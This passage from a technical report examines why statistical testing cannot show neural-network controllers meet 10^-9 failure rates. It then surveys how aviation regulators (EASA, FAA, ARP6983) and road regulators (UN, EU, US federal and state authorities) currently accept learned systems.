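where n is the number of images, t the margin and 1 − α the confidence level. Levy and Perl point out that a developer can calculate n in advance, but they don't give the number for their own example. At 99% confidence, with t = 10^-9, it is 2.3 × 10^18. At a million images a second, the test would take 73,000 years, even if the network never made a mistake. A simple pass-or-fail test with no failures needs 4.6 billion images, which at that speed takes 77 minutes. Levy and Perl do warn that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. Here it makes the test impossible.

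A tighter formula would fix that, but the method has other problems. It starts from images that the network already gets right, so it ignores any pedestrian whom the network misses in the unaltered image. It also compares a probability per image with a limit per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so if any error counted as a failure, the limit per image would be 2.8 × 10^-14. An error in one image seldom matters, but a run of errors might, and finding out whether it does requires analyzing the closed loop.

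The bell curve is a bigger worry because a check on 1,000 samples can't show whether it holds far enough from the middle. A probability of 10^-9 lies six standard deviations out, while the most extreme of 1,000 samples usually lies a little over three. The sampling method was off by less than 1% when compared with exact counts on small ACAS Xu networks. That is good accuracy for a failure rate of a few per cent, but even a 0.1% error is a million times the 10^-9 target.

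Levy and Perl concede that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that the certificate no longer holds if real conditions differ from the tested range. They present the braking system as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for it. Most safety cases lack the proposal's two best features. Someone with public authority has to state the acceptable failure rate before the test, and anyone can repeat the test after an update without seeing inside the network.

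### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation rules assign every piece of software a development assurance level based on the worst effect an error in it could have: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for none. Regulators have so far limited learned systems to level C and below.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most detailed position. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, issued in March 2024, states that EASA will not initially accept learned components containing items at assurance level A or B, because experience is limited and methods for the higher levels are missing. EASA promises to revisit this limit as experience grows. Applicants may not lower the assurance level of items inside a learned component. The levels in the title refer to the division of work between human and machine, not to assurance. EASA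 (2026) describes Level 1 as help for a human who decides, Level 2 as automatic action under human oversight, and Level 3 as operation with little or no human intervention.

The guidance does not require a set number of test hours. Where the safety assessment needs a figure, the applicant must turn the network's measured performance into a cautious estimate of the probability of each kind of failure. One suggested method is to take the error rate on the training data, add an allowance for how much worse the network may perform on new data, and work out how the surrounding system changes the result. EASA cautions that such error rates are averages and acknowledges that linking them to safety analysis is still a research problem. It also wants applicants who rely on redundant components to check that the components' errors are uncorrelated.

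None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It covers Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

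In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue of the guidance that would extend it to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3. Comments closed on 12 August. A blog post on the draft, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two changes relevant to the shortage of test hours. Applicants could gather evidence through "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside normal flights. An applicant who shows that a system makes flying safer overall could also have the system's required assurance level lowered by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

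ARP6983, known in Europe as ED-324, is the industry standard from SAE International and EUROCAE that should fill in the detail. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), regulators are expected to recognize it as a way of complying with the coming rules. SAE International and EUROCAE committee members told the FAA in a presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), that the draft of the first issue is limited to supervised learning, with networks that stay fixed in service, at level C or below. Developers can't use the standard if the hazard assessment gives a higher level.

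The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027. On the separate scales used for air traffic control software, the draft allows one level, SWAL 2 (AL 3 on another scale), that EASA's 2024 guidance excludes.

The FAA has set out principles instead of limits. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) keeps the existing safety requirements for aircraft systems and would introduce AI step by step, starting with lower-risk uses. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and calls for different assurance methods for each. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's warning that learning AI may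 adapt in ways that weaken its original safety. A fixed network can be updated frequently, but the need to assure each update limits how often this can happen, according to the roadmap as quoted by Unmanned Airspace.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Learning covered | Highest level for aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance, Issue 02 | In use, not binding | Supervised and unsupervised | C |
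| EASA guidance, proposed Issue 03 | Draft, comments closed | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Depends on the final text |
| ARP6983/ED-324, Issue 1 | Draft | Supervised, fixed in service | C |
| FAA roadmap | Published, a plan and not a rule | Learned and learning AI, treated separately | None stated |

Level C corresponds to failures that may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, a rate that a large airline fleet could confirm in weeks. Regulators have therefore allowed learned components only up to roughly the level that operating experience could check. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that existing development processes have worked up to level C for a few applications, such as a network that classifies runway signs, and that higher levels need new methods.

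The collision-avoidance network in the earlier example would fall outside these limits unless its maker could show that the pilot or an independent monitor keeps bad advice from causing anything worse than a major failure. The wingman network, which was trained by reinforcement learning, would fall outside the first issue of ARP6983 at any level. Hobbs and Li consider run-time assurance, which the ASTM monitor standard covers, the most likely way to certify advanced controllers in the near term.

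No aviation document sets a number of flight hours that a learned controller must complete to prove its reliability. The limit of 10^-9 per hour still applies to catastrophic failure conditions, as it does for any aircraft system. Because testing cannot show that a network meets this limit, regulators have kept networks out of roles where it would apply to them directly.

### What road regulators accept

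Road rules have no equivalent of the level C ceiling. A network may control the whole car once its maker has shown what the rules require.

UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries outside North America apply, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's attention, now at up to 130 km/h. Its standard is how a competent and careful human driver would perform in particular situations, not a crash rate. In one of its models for a car cutting in, the human driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the danger and another 0.75 to start braking. The automated system must avoid any collision that this driver could have avoided. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, completed in draft in early 2026, requires a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, physical tests and monitoring in service, but sets no numerical failure rate.

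The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to choose and justify their own acceptance criteria. A note in the regulation suggests 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation as an indication, based on European accident data, but lets manufacturers use other measures. This is rather stricter than the US death rate for human driving, which is about 2.7 × 10^-7 per hour at 25 mph. By the rule of three, showing that a vehicle meets the suggested figure from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at that speed. The regulation instead accepts an argument built from simulation, track tests, road tests and an audit, so the questions about how to combine different kinds of evidence remain.

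In the United States, no federal agency approves a car before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, none of which tests how well an automated system drives. NHTSA collects crash reports and can order a recall when it finds an unreasonable risk. In January 2025 it proposed a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would review companies' safety cases, with UL 4600 as a reference.

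States decide whether self-driving cars may operate on their roads. In 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed requiring developers to complete at least 50,000 test miles at each permit stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. This requirement can only screen out bad systems. Driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash would show, at 95% confidence, that a car has fewer than 60 such crashes per million miles. The human benchmark that Waymo uses for its cities is 3.77 per million miles.
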